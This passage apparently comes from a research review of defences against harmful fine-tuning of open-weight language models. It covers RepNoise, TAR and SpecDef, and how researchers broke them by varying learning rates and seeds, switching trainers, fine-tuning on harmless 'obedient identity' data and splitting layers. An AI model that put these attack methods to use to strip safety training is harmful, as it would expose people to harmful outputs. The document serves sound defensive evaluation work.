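Qi and colleagues then repeated the attacks on RepNoise, replacing the original group's own training loop with the supervised fine-tuning trainer from Hugging Face, a company whose software libraries many developers use. They kept the same checkpoint, data, learning rates and number of passes. These attacks broke the defence more consistently than the shuffled attacks with the original code, and the RepNoise model ended up as vulnerable as the undefended one.

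Besides using a different trainer, the new code counted the loss on different tokens, and the attacked models chose their test answers with some randomness instead of by greedy decoding. The change in decoding probably mattered little, because Rosati and colleagues had compared greedy decoding with a similar random method after three attacks, and the scores differed by at most 0.02. The experiment does not separate the effect of the loss from that of the trainer's other details, but an attacker does not need to know which mattered.

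Rosati's group had used the same Hugging Face library once, for their attacks with 100 examples. The one that used BeaverTails was apparently too weak to show whether RepNoise can withstand the standard trainer on familiar data. The defended model scored 0.06, but the undefended model also reached only 0.06 in a similar attack with 100 BeaverTails examples.

The standard-trainer result is also relevant to weak resistance, the more modest aim of making an attack take longer. The smallest attack in the re-run used 1,000 examples in batches of four, or 250 weight updates. If RepNoise delayed the attack at all, the delay was too short to detect after those 250 updates.

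### Errors in the original code and data

Qi and colleagues found three mistakes in the original implementation.

The first mistake was in the attack's loss. Examples in a batch differ in length, so the code pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens. The training library skips a token only if its label is −100, but the original code used the whole input as labels. The attack therefore trained the model to predict the questions and the padding as well as the harmful answers. Part of each update was useless to an attacker, which may have weakened the attack. It still took the undefended model to 0.73, so the mistake alone cannot explain RepNoise's low scores, but it could have made the difference for a model that was harder to attack.

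The second mistake was that 75.3 per cent of the test set, or about 226 questions in a set of 300, also appeared in the data for training and attacking RepNoise. Rosati and colleagues had written that they always evaluated attacked models on unseen samples, so they were evidently unaware of the overlap.

The overlap affects the two models differently. The attack trained both the undefended model and the RepNoise model on many of the test questions, which should make their answers to those questions more harmful. But RepNoise had already trained its model on these questions with the opposite aim, which should make its answers less harmful. The overlap may therefore have widened the gap between the two models, though nobody has measured by how much.

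The third mistake was that the original code accepted every "unsafe" label in BeaverTails as it stood. The dataset contains repeated questions with different answers and conflicting safety labels, and Qi's team argue that a majority vote should settle such cases. Without one, some harmless material may have entered the training, attack and test data, though Qi's team give no estimate of how much.

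To test whether the overlap explained their own results, Qi and colleagues built new datasets that shared nothing with the old training data or with each other. They kept to BeaverTails because the RepNoise paper claimed protection only against in-distribution data (data of the same kind, from the same source). For the attack, they removed everything in RepNoise's training set, kept examples that a majority of labels marked unsafe, and chose the most harmful answer for each repeated question. This left 4,986 examples. The test set came from a separate BeaverTails collection of 700 harmful questions. Removing overlaps left 699, covering all 14 categories of harm.

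The Princeton and Google researchers attacked the models with 1,000 examples and with all 4,986, using the standard trainer. They found no significant difference between the models with and without RepNoise.

This is the most damaging of the results with harmful data, because it contradicts the claim that RepNoise generalizes to unseen examples from the same source. The defence had held in the original group's test with 5,000 unseen BeaverTails examples, an attack of almost the same size. The results may disagree because a random split of a dataset with repeated questions can put the same question on both sides, so the "unseen" examples may not have been entirely new. The trainers also differed, and Qi's team had picked the most harmful answers, which probably made their attack somewhat stronger. They did not run the new data through the original code, so the separate effect of the cleaner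 data is unknown.

### Harmful answers after harmless training

Qi and colleagues also tested the explanation that RepNoise works by removing harmful information. They argue that if a model has lost the information it needs for a task, training it on data with no information about that task should not restore the ability.

They tried two sets of 100 harmless examples. The first teaches the model a new identity as an absolutely obedient assistant, and its answers open by agreeing to help. The second consists of ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public dataset for training models to follow instructions. Some of the same researchers had selected these 100 in an earlier study because their representations resemble those of harmful examples.

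The attacks made 25 passes over the data in batches of 64, or about 50 updates. The team estimated that the attacks used between a third and a half of the computation of the original attack with 10,000 examples. The team ran each attack five times and tested the models on BeaverTails, HEx-PHI and SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 harmful instructions in 45 categories. In both cases, the RepNoise model largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions. The team concluded that RepNoise may not have removed the information at all.

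Rosati and colleagues had run similar tests, with 10 examples of the obedient identity and with the full Alpaca dataset of 52,002 examples. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (completely harmful).

| Harmless training data | Undefended model, before and after | RepNoise model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient identity, 10 examples | 1.02 → 4.2 | 1.03 → 3.4 |
| Alpaca, 52,002 examples | 1.02 → 1.68 | 1.16 → 2.13 |

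The group wrote that RepNoise defends against both the identity data and Alpaca, which is hard to reconcile with their results. On the identity data, RepNoise prevented only about a quarter of the increase in harmfulness. On Alpaca, the score rose by 0.97 points with RepNoise and 0.66 without it, so the defence made the increase larger. The group acknowledged that RepNoise was slightly more susceptible to Alpaca, but noted that a score of 2.13 is still far from a large increase in harmfulness.

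They ran these tests on a model with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=4$, whereas the released checkpoint has $\beta=0.001$. The two groups tested different versions of RepNoise, so their scores are not directly comparable. But linear probes had shown a clear loss of information about harmfulness at $\beta=4$. If the model in the table is like the probed model, even the version with the best evidence that this information had been removed became much more harmful after training on 10 harmless examples.

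Harmless training does not always have this effect. When Rosati's group trained RepNoise models to turn text into structured data, four of the five scored 0.02 or less on the harmfulness classifier before any attack, and the fifth scored 0.16. Tasks like extracting the details of a video game don't teach a model to agree to requests, which is almost all that the obedient-identity data teaches.

### Whether recovery proves that the information remained

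To answer harmful questions, a model needs at least a willingness to comply and some harmful knowledge. Harmless examples can supply the willingness. If RepNoise had removed only the knowledge, one would expect the retrained model to comply but produce nonsense or vague filler. Its high scores suggest that its answers contained harmful information. A hundred harmless examples cannot have taught it about dozens of kinds of harm, so that information must have come from the weights.

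The style of the answers alone seems unlikely to account for the scores on all three tests. The BeaverTails classifier can give high scores based on style, as it did for a model with random weights after it had trained on 10,000 harmful examples. But that model had harmful text to imitate, and here there was none. On HEx-PHI, Qi and colleagues also used GPT-4 as the judge and counted only answers with the worst possible rating.

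When the team tested the models trained on the obedient identity, they put each question inside the same instructions to obey that the training data had used. The result therefore combines the effects of fine-tuning and prompting, and one should not credit the whole effect to 100 training examples. This makes no difference to an attacker, who controls both. It also does not weaken the case for retention, because the instructions, like the training examples, contain no harmful knowledge.

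RepNoise may also have removed some information, which the model then rebuilt from what was left. Advice on picking pockets, for example, draws on general knowledge about crowds, clothing and distraction, none of which RepNoise was designed to erase, so a model that had lost its stored answers could still work out new ones. Recovery after harmless training therefore does not strictly prove that the original information stayed in place. It does show that whatever RepNoise removed was not essential to answering harmful questions, so a defender has little reason to care whether the model kept the information or rebuilt it.

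Qi's team offer the test as a way to refute claims of unlearning (training meant to remove knowledge or an ability). It can't confirm them, because a model that passed might still regain the knowledge or ability after fine-tuning on another dataset. For RepNoise, the result agrees with the probes at $\beta=0.001$, which found almost as much information about harmfulness in the defended model as in the original. The explanation that the defence works by removing harmful information now looks wrong, at least for the released model.

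This finding is separate from whether RepNoise works as claimed. The RepNoise paper's main claim was that the method resists harmful data of a familiar kind, and the runs with shuffled data and the standard trainer are evidence against that. The paper also claimed that RepNoise defends against harmless and identity-shifting data, but neither the paper's own scores nor the tests by Qi's team support this.

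### What the team recommended

Qi and colleagues end with a checklist for evaluating such defences. They recommend repeating every attack with several random seeds and reporting the worst result for the defence, because an attacker will keep the best of several attempts. They also recommend using attack software that many people have already tested, since a faulty attack makes a defence look strong. Evaluators should either state exactly which attacks a defence covers or search the whole range, including the learning rate, number of steps, data and fine-tuning method. The team admit that such a search is often very difficult.

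The list also includes running a wide set of ordinary benchmarks, to catch damage to a model's usefulness or its other safety training. Anyone who claims that a model has unlearned something should check whether the knowledge returns when they reword the prompt or fine-tune on unrelated data. Elsewhere in the paper, the team say that evaluators should design attacks for the specific defence they are testing, and should not let an average over many similar attacks hide the few that succeed.

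The original RepNoise paper does fairly well on some of these points. It tests for lost capability, excessive refusals and social bias, and it reports several successful attacks on its own defence. Its worst omission was not repeating the attacks. Five shuffled runs, using code the researchers already had, would have shown the defence failing at two of the three learning rates in the paper's main table.

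In the abstract for their ICLR poster, Qi and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state. But they credit both defences as early progress, think further changes might improve them, and accept that they "may still increase the costs to adversaries in some cases". They also suggest that a defence could be useful under a weaker threat model, for example by reducing the chance that an innocent user's fine-tuning accidentally removes a model's safety training. RepNoise does not seem well suited to that role, because ordinary Alpaca training made it more harmful than the undefended model.

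The team did not measure how much RepNoise raises an attacker's costs on average. An attacker using the original attack code might need a few extra runs, at about a dollar each. The team found no extra cost for an attacker using the standard trainer.

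## Tests alongside other defences, and what researchers concluded

### TAR's comparison with RepNoise

The developers of TAR, the other defence that Qi's team studied, also attacked RepNoise in a comparison of their own.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, train a model against simulated attacks. They first give it an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. At each later step, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the current weights on harmful data for 64 updates, and the developers measure at intervals how unsafe the attacked weights have become. They then go back to the weights from before the attack and adjust them so that the same attack would do less damage. The objective is

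$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term in TAR's loss is the damage after an attack, averaged over several kinds of attack, and the second preserves ordinary abilities. When the aim is to preserve refusals, the damage term is low if the attacked model still favours a refusal over a harmful answer. Calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights alters the outcome of 64 attack updates would take too much computation, so TAR uses the gradient at the attacked weights as an approximation. Unlike TAR, RepNoise does not simulate attacks during training.

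To compare refusal defences, Tamirisa's team ran five attacks on each model. Each attack made ten passes, or about 170 to 340 weight updates, over Toxic-DPO, a set of 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Learning rates ranged from $1\times10^{-5}$ to $4\times10^{-5}$. The team then measured how often a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals) from the HarmBench benchmark succeeded. They also scored the models' conversational quality before the attacks with MT-Bench, where higher scores are better.

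| Model | MT-Bench before attack | Jailbreak success before attack | Jailbreak success after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only (Llama-3-8B) | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| RepNoise (Llama-2-7B) | 6.2 | 18.8% | 74.5% |
| TAR (Llama-3-8B) | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |

RepNoise did no better than ordinary refusal training, and Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that it is not robust to their attacks. But the RepNoise model was a Llama 2, the other two were Llama 3 models, and no undefended Llama 2 was attacked for comparison. The results therefore cannot show how much RepNoise helped, or whether it caused any of the gap in conversational quality. TAR's lower score after the attacks is a real but modest improvement over the same base model, and TAR made that model twice as easy to jailbreak before the attacks.

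Because RepNoise is so sensitive to settings and random seeds, comparisons run by the developers of a rival defence may underestimate it. A team that tries only a few plausible settings may train a poor version, and its score would then be weak evidence of how well the method can work at its best. The score would still give some indication of what a developer who adopted RepNoise could expect. Testing the released checkpoint avoids this problem because RepNoise's developers chose its settings.

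The TAR comparison also used different attack data, Toxic-DPO instead of BeaverTails. RepNoise's developers had already found that it fails against unfamiliar harmful questions. The comparison adds evidence of that failure but does not test the claim about familiar data.

The RepNoise researchers were in the same position when they tested other people's methods. One version of their paper adds results for Vaccine, a defence by Huang and colleagues that trains a model to tolerate disturbances to its embeddings. They report two values of Vaccine's main setting, a much smaller search than they gave RepNoise. With both values, Vaccine scored between 0.70 and 0.76 in the four attacks at the two higher learning rates, about the same as no defence. Vaccine was also built for a defender who keeps control of the fine-tuning, so its failure on released weights is unsurprising.

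TAR's developers revised their results after the first release. They found that the data for preserving ordinary abilities contained some of the material TAR was meant to suppress, and that a fault in the data-loading software had overridden their random seeds, so their tests had reused orderings of the data from training. After correcting the fault, they confirmed Qi's team's finding that TAR's resistance to attacks of 1,000 steps varies with the order of the data. They report that it stays consistent for 500 steps.

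### How the RepNoise authors narrowed their claims

The title of the RepNoise paper became more cautious over time. In the first version's title, representation noising "effectively prevents" harmful fine-tuning. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) changed this to "can prevent" in *Representation noising can prevent harmful fine-tuning on LLMs*, and in the NeurIPS proceedings they call the method "A Defence Mechanism Against Harmful Finetuning".

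According to the abstract of the "can prevent" version, the defence generalizes to unseen kinds of harm if they are "drawn from the same distribution of the attack set". The introduction describes RepNoise as the first effective defence against "in-distribution" attacks, with a footnote that it "should not yet be considered as a comprehensive defence".

In their limitations section, Rosati and colleagues write that defenders are unlikely to have data that overlaps much with the attacker's, and that this limits how effective the method can be. They also think RepNoise could be improved "quite simply" with a wider search over settings and more defensive data.

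They did not narrow their explanation of why the method works. In the same version, they still write that RepNoise "does indeed remove information about harmful representations across all layers", although the probes on the main model had shown almost no such loss. They also repeat that RepNoise can mitigate attacks that use harmless and identity-shifting data.

The acknowledgements thank Xiangyu Qi and Boyi Wei, two authors of the Princeton and Google study, and Tiansheng Huang, who developed Vaccine, for discussions and feedback. They do not say whether those discussions led to any of the changes.

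### RepNoise in its authors' later tests

In February 2026, Rosati, three other RepNoise authors and three new colleagues released *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. One of its main findings is that "all prior methods fail under standard fine-tuning when learning rates are varied", and those methods include RepNoise.

For these tests, Rosati and colleagues adopted improvements that Qi's team had recommended, such as shuffling the data differently for each of three seeds. They attacked the released RepNoise model with BeaverTails in batches of six. Every ten updates, they had the model answer 64 test questions, and they stopped the attack once their classifier judged more than 60 per cent of the answers harmful. To tell a successful attack from a collapsed model, they also stopped if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled.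 None of the RepNoise runs below ended in collapse.

| Learning rate | Updates until harmful: undefended Llama-3.1-8B | Updates until harmful: RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| $1\times10^{-6}$ | 293 | Not reached (10% harmful after 2,597) |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 96 | 216 |
| $8\times10^{-6}$ | 76 | 143 |
| $1\times10^{-5}$ | 63 | 130 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 40 | 63 |

The last row contradicts the main result of 2024. The highest learning rate here, $3\times10^{-5}$, was the lowest in the original main test, where RepNoise withstood 10,000 examples with a harmfulness score of 0.12. Here it failed after 63 updates, or fewer than 400 examples. The two tests measure harm slightly differently, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. Poor tuning by a rival group can't explain it either, because Rosati's group ran the attack on their own checkpoint, using data from the source it was built to resist.

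RepNoise may still have delayed the attacks. The defended model lasted 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as the undefended one at the four higher rates, and it resisted the attack at the lowest rate. The two columns come from different base models, so RepNoise may not account for all of the difference. Even if it does, it delays an attacker who avoids the lowest rate by at most 120 updates. This is consistent with the results from Qi's team, who found no benefit from RepNoise in attacks that lasted at least 250 updates.

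The 2026 paper also tests whether defences can keep a model from relearning dangerous biology. The models came from several earlier projects, including *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) by Che, Casper and colleagues, Rosati among them. One model was a version of RepNoise trained for unlearning. The attacker fine-tuned each model on 1,020 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of expert knowledge related to biological weapons. An attack counted as successful if the model then reached 60 per cent accuracy on 255 other questions.

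The comparison includes *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, which filters dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model learns little of it. A fine-tuning attack then has to teach the model the subject instead of uncovering knowledge it already has. RepNoise and TAR, by contrast, try to suppress a capability after the model has acquired it.

| Model | Accuracy at start | Updates at $1\times10^{-6}$ | Updates at $5\times10^{-6}$ | Updates at $1\times10^{-5}$ | Updates at $3\times10^{-5}$ |
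|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | 33% | Not reached in 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29% | Not reached in 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | 41% | Not tested | Not tested | Not reached in 510 | 126 |

Filtering resisted attack longest, while RepNoise added only 10 to 23 updates at the learning rates that broke it. But at $1\times10^{-5}$, where the usual attack had failed, Rosati and colleagues broke the filtered model in only about 200 steps by averaging the gradient over more examples before each update. They take this as a sign that filtering may leave the gradients noisy, which would slow an attacker without stopping one. The filtered model was also pretrained separately and is not a Llama, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

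Filtering has practical limits as well. Developers have to choose it before pretraining, whereas they can apply RepNoise to a finished model. Filtering suits harms that depend on specialised knowledge, but BeaverTails consists largely of requests that a model can answer without it, such as writing abuse or suggesting ways to steal from a till.

### Slowing the optimiser directly

The main purpose of the 2026 paper is to find out whether a defender can make fine-tuning slow in a provable way. It starts from standard results on how many steps an optimiser needs. For a well-behaved (convex) loss, the best method that uses only gradients is sure to come within $\epsilon$ of the minimum after

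$$k \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}} \;-\; 1$$

steps, where $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $\theta_*$ the attacker's goal, and $L$ a bound on how sharply the loss surface curves. A defender could try to increase the distance $\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|$, but fine-tuning usually ends close to where it began, and the paper describes gradient-ascent methods for increasing the distance as ineffective. (RepNoise includes gradient ascent as one of its three terms.) That leaves $L$. On a sharply curved surface a large step overshoots, so the attacker has to use a learning rate of around $1/L$. If $L$ is large enough, the updates become too small to have any effect.

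The formula gives a number of steps that is always enough, not a minimum that every attack must take. Raising $L$ therefore weakens the attacker's guarantee, but the experiments have to show whether a particular attack will be slow.

The group's method, SpecDef, raises the curvature by changing a few weight matrices. Any matrix can be written as $\theta = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ rotate a vector and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ stretches it. The entries of $\Sigma$ are the singular values. SpecDef multiplies the 25 largest by a factor $\alpha$, which gives a new diagonal $\tilde\Sigma$, and inserts an extra layer that cancels the change:

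$$\big(U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^{\top}\big)\big(U\tilde\Sigma V^{\top}\big) = U\Sigma V^{\top} = \theta$$

The model computes the same outputs as before but responds very differently to training. With $\alpha$ at one million in five layers of Llama-3.1-8B, scores on ordinary benchmarks moved by a point at most, but every BeaverTails attack, at all five learning rates, wrecked the model within ten updates.

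Unlike RepNoise, SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning just as thoroughly, which the group acknowledge as a limitation.

It also fails against an informed attacker, who can simply multiply the two layers back together, as the paper acknowledges. The paper's main negative result covers defenders who hide the change better. Suppose a layer's largest singular value is $\sigma$. An attacker can split the layer into two whose largest singular values are $r$ and $\sigma/r$. The larger of these is smallest when $r=\sqrt{\sigma}$. Splitting into $k$ layers brings the value down to $\sigma^{1/k}$. For a network of $n$ layers, this takes at most $(k-1)n$ extra layers, so the number of extra layers grows only linearly with $k$, while the defender's advantage shrinks to its $k$-th root.

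The group confirmed this on a Llama model with one treated layer. With $\alpha$ at one billion, an attack failed at first. It succeeded in 30 steps after they added three layers, which reduces a factor of a billion to about 178. On a model with 360 million parameters and every layer treated, undoing an $\alpha$ of ten million took about ten times as many parameters and lengthened each training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

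According to a companion theorem, a defender can raise curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices, given fairly standard assumptions about the data and the network. The attack therefore applies to every defence that works by raising curvature. Rosati and colleagues conclude that these defences may help prevent accidental loss of safety training but cannot protect against a capable attacker, and they suggest hardware controls and encryption instead.

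### A new explanation of RepNoise's resistance

The theorem does not apply directly to RepNoise. The group found that the weights of models with earlier defences had singular values much like those of the undefended model, so these defences had not raised the curvature. The 2026 paper proposes that RepNoise may instead leave the loss surface unusually flat in the directions that lead to harmful behaviour. In runs where RepNoise held, the gradient became very small and the loss stopped falling.

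Theorem 1 of the RepNoise paper set the curvature term to zero. The new account attributes the resistance mainly to curvature, and it can hold even if the harmful information remains.

The group tested the idea by turning SpecDef into an attack, applying it with $\alpha=10$, enough to steepen the surface without ruining the model. RepNoise, which had withstood 510 updates on the biology questions, now failed after 26. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the undefended model also trained faster after the same treatment, in 20 updates instead of 100. In addition, the scores without the treatment match those at the lowest learning rate, $1\times10^{-6}$, and raising that rate fivefold alone broke RepNoise in 40 updates.

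Tests with AdaHessian, an optimiser that estimates curvature and adjusts its steps accordingly, give better support to the idea that RepNoise works by flattening the loss surface. If it does, an optimiser that compensates for flatness should remove its advantage. With the ordinary optimiser at a learning rate of $1\times10^{-6}$, the undefended model reached the target in 93 updates, while the RepNoise model did not reach it during the run. With AdaHessian at the same rate, the RepNoise model reached it in about 65 updates, compared with 146 for the undefended model.

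Rosati and colleagues also considered whether RepNoise makes the gradients noisy. They think noisy gradients are unlikely to be the main cause, because larger batches and averaged gradients did not materially weaken most of the defences. They present flatness as the explanation most consistent with their results, but do not claim to have proven it.

### Standardised tests

Most of these comparisons used different models, data and measures of harm. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a common procedure that uses nine kinds of attack and tries 40 configurations of each attack on each model. It keeps the configuration that makes the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10 per cent. This limit prevents an attack that only breaks the model from counting as a success.

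RepNoise is not among the defences they tested. Their toolkit re-implements seven others, including TAR and Booster, a 2024 method by Huang and colleagues that tries to weaken the effect of harmful updates. Their main comparison covers 21 models. Five of these, including one defended with TAR, are defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose weights the defences' developers had released.

Each of the 21 models failed against at least one attack, with a worst harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples written in the style of a jailbreak. A search over 40 configurations is much harder to withstand than the three learning rates in RepNoise's original main test, though these results do not measure RepNoise itself.

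Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and others of how such defences hold up after publication. Developers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other teams run the attacks, the best defences last several hundred steps.
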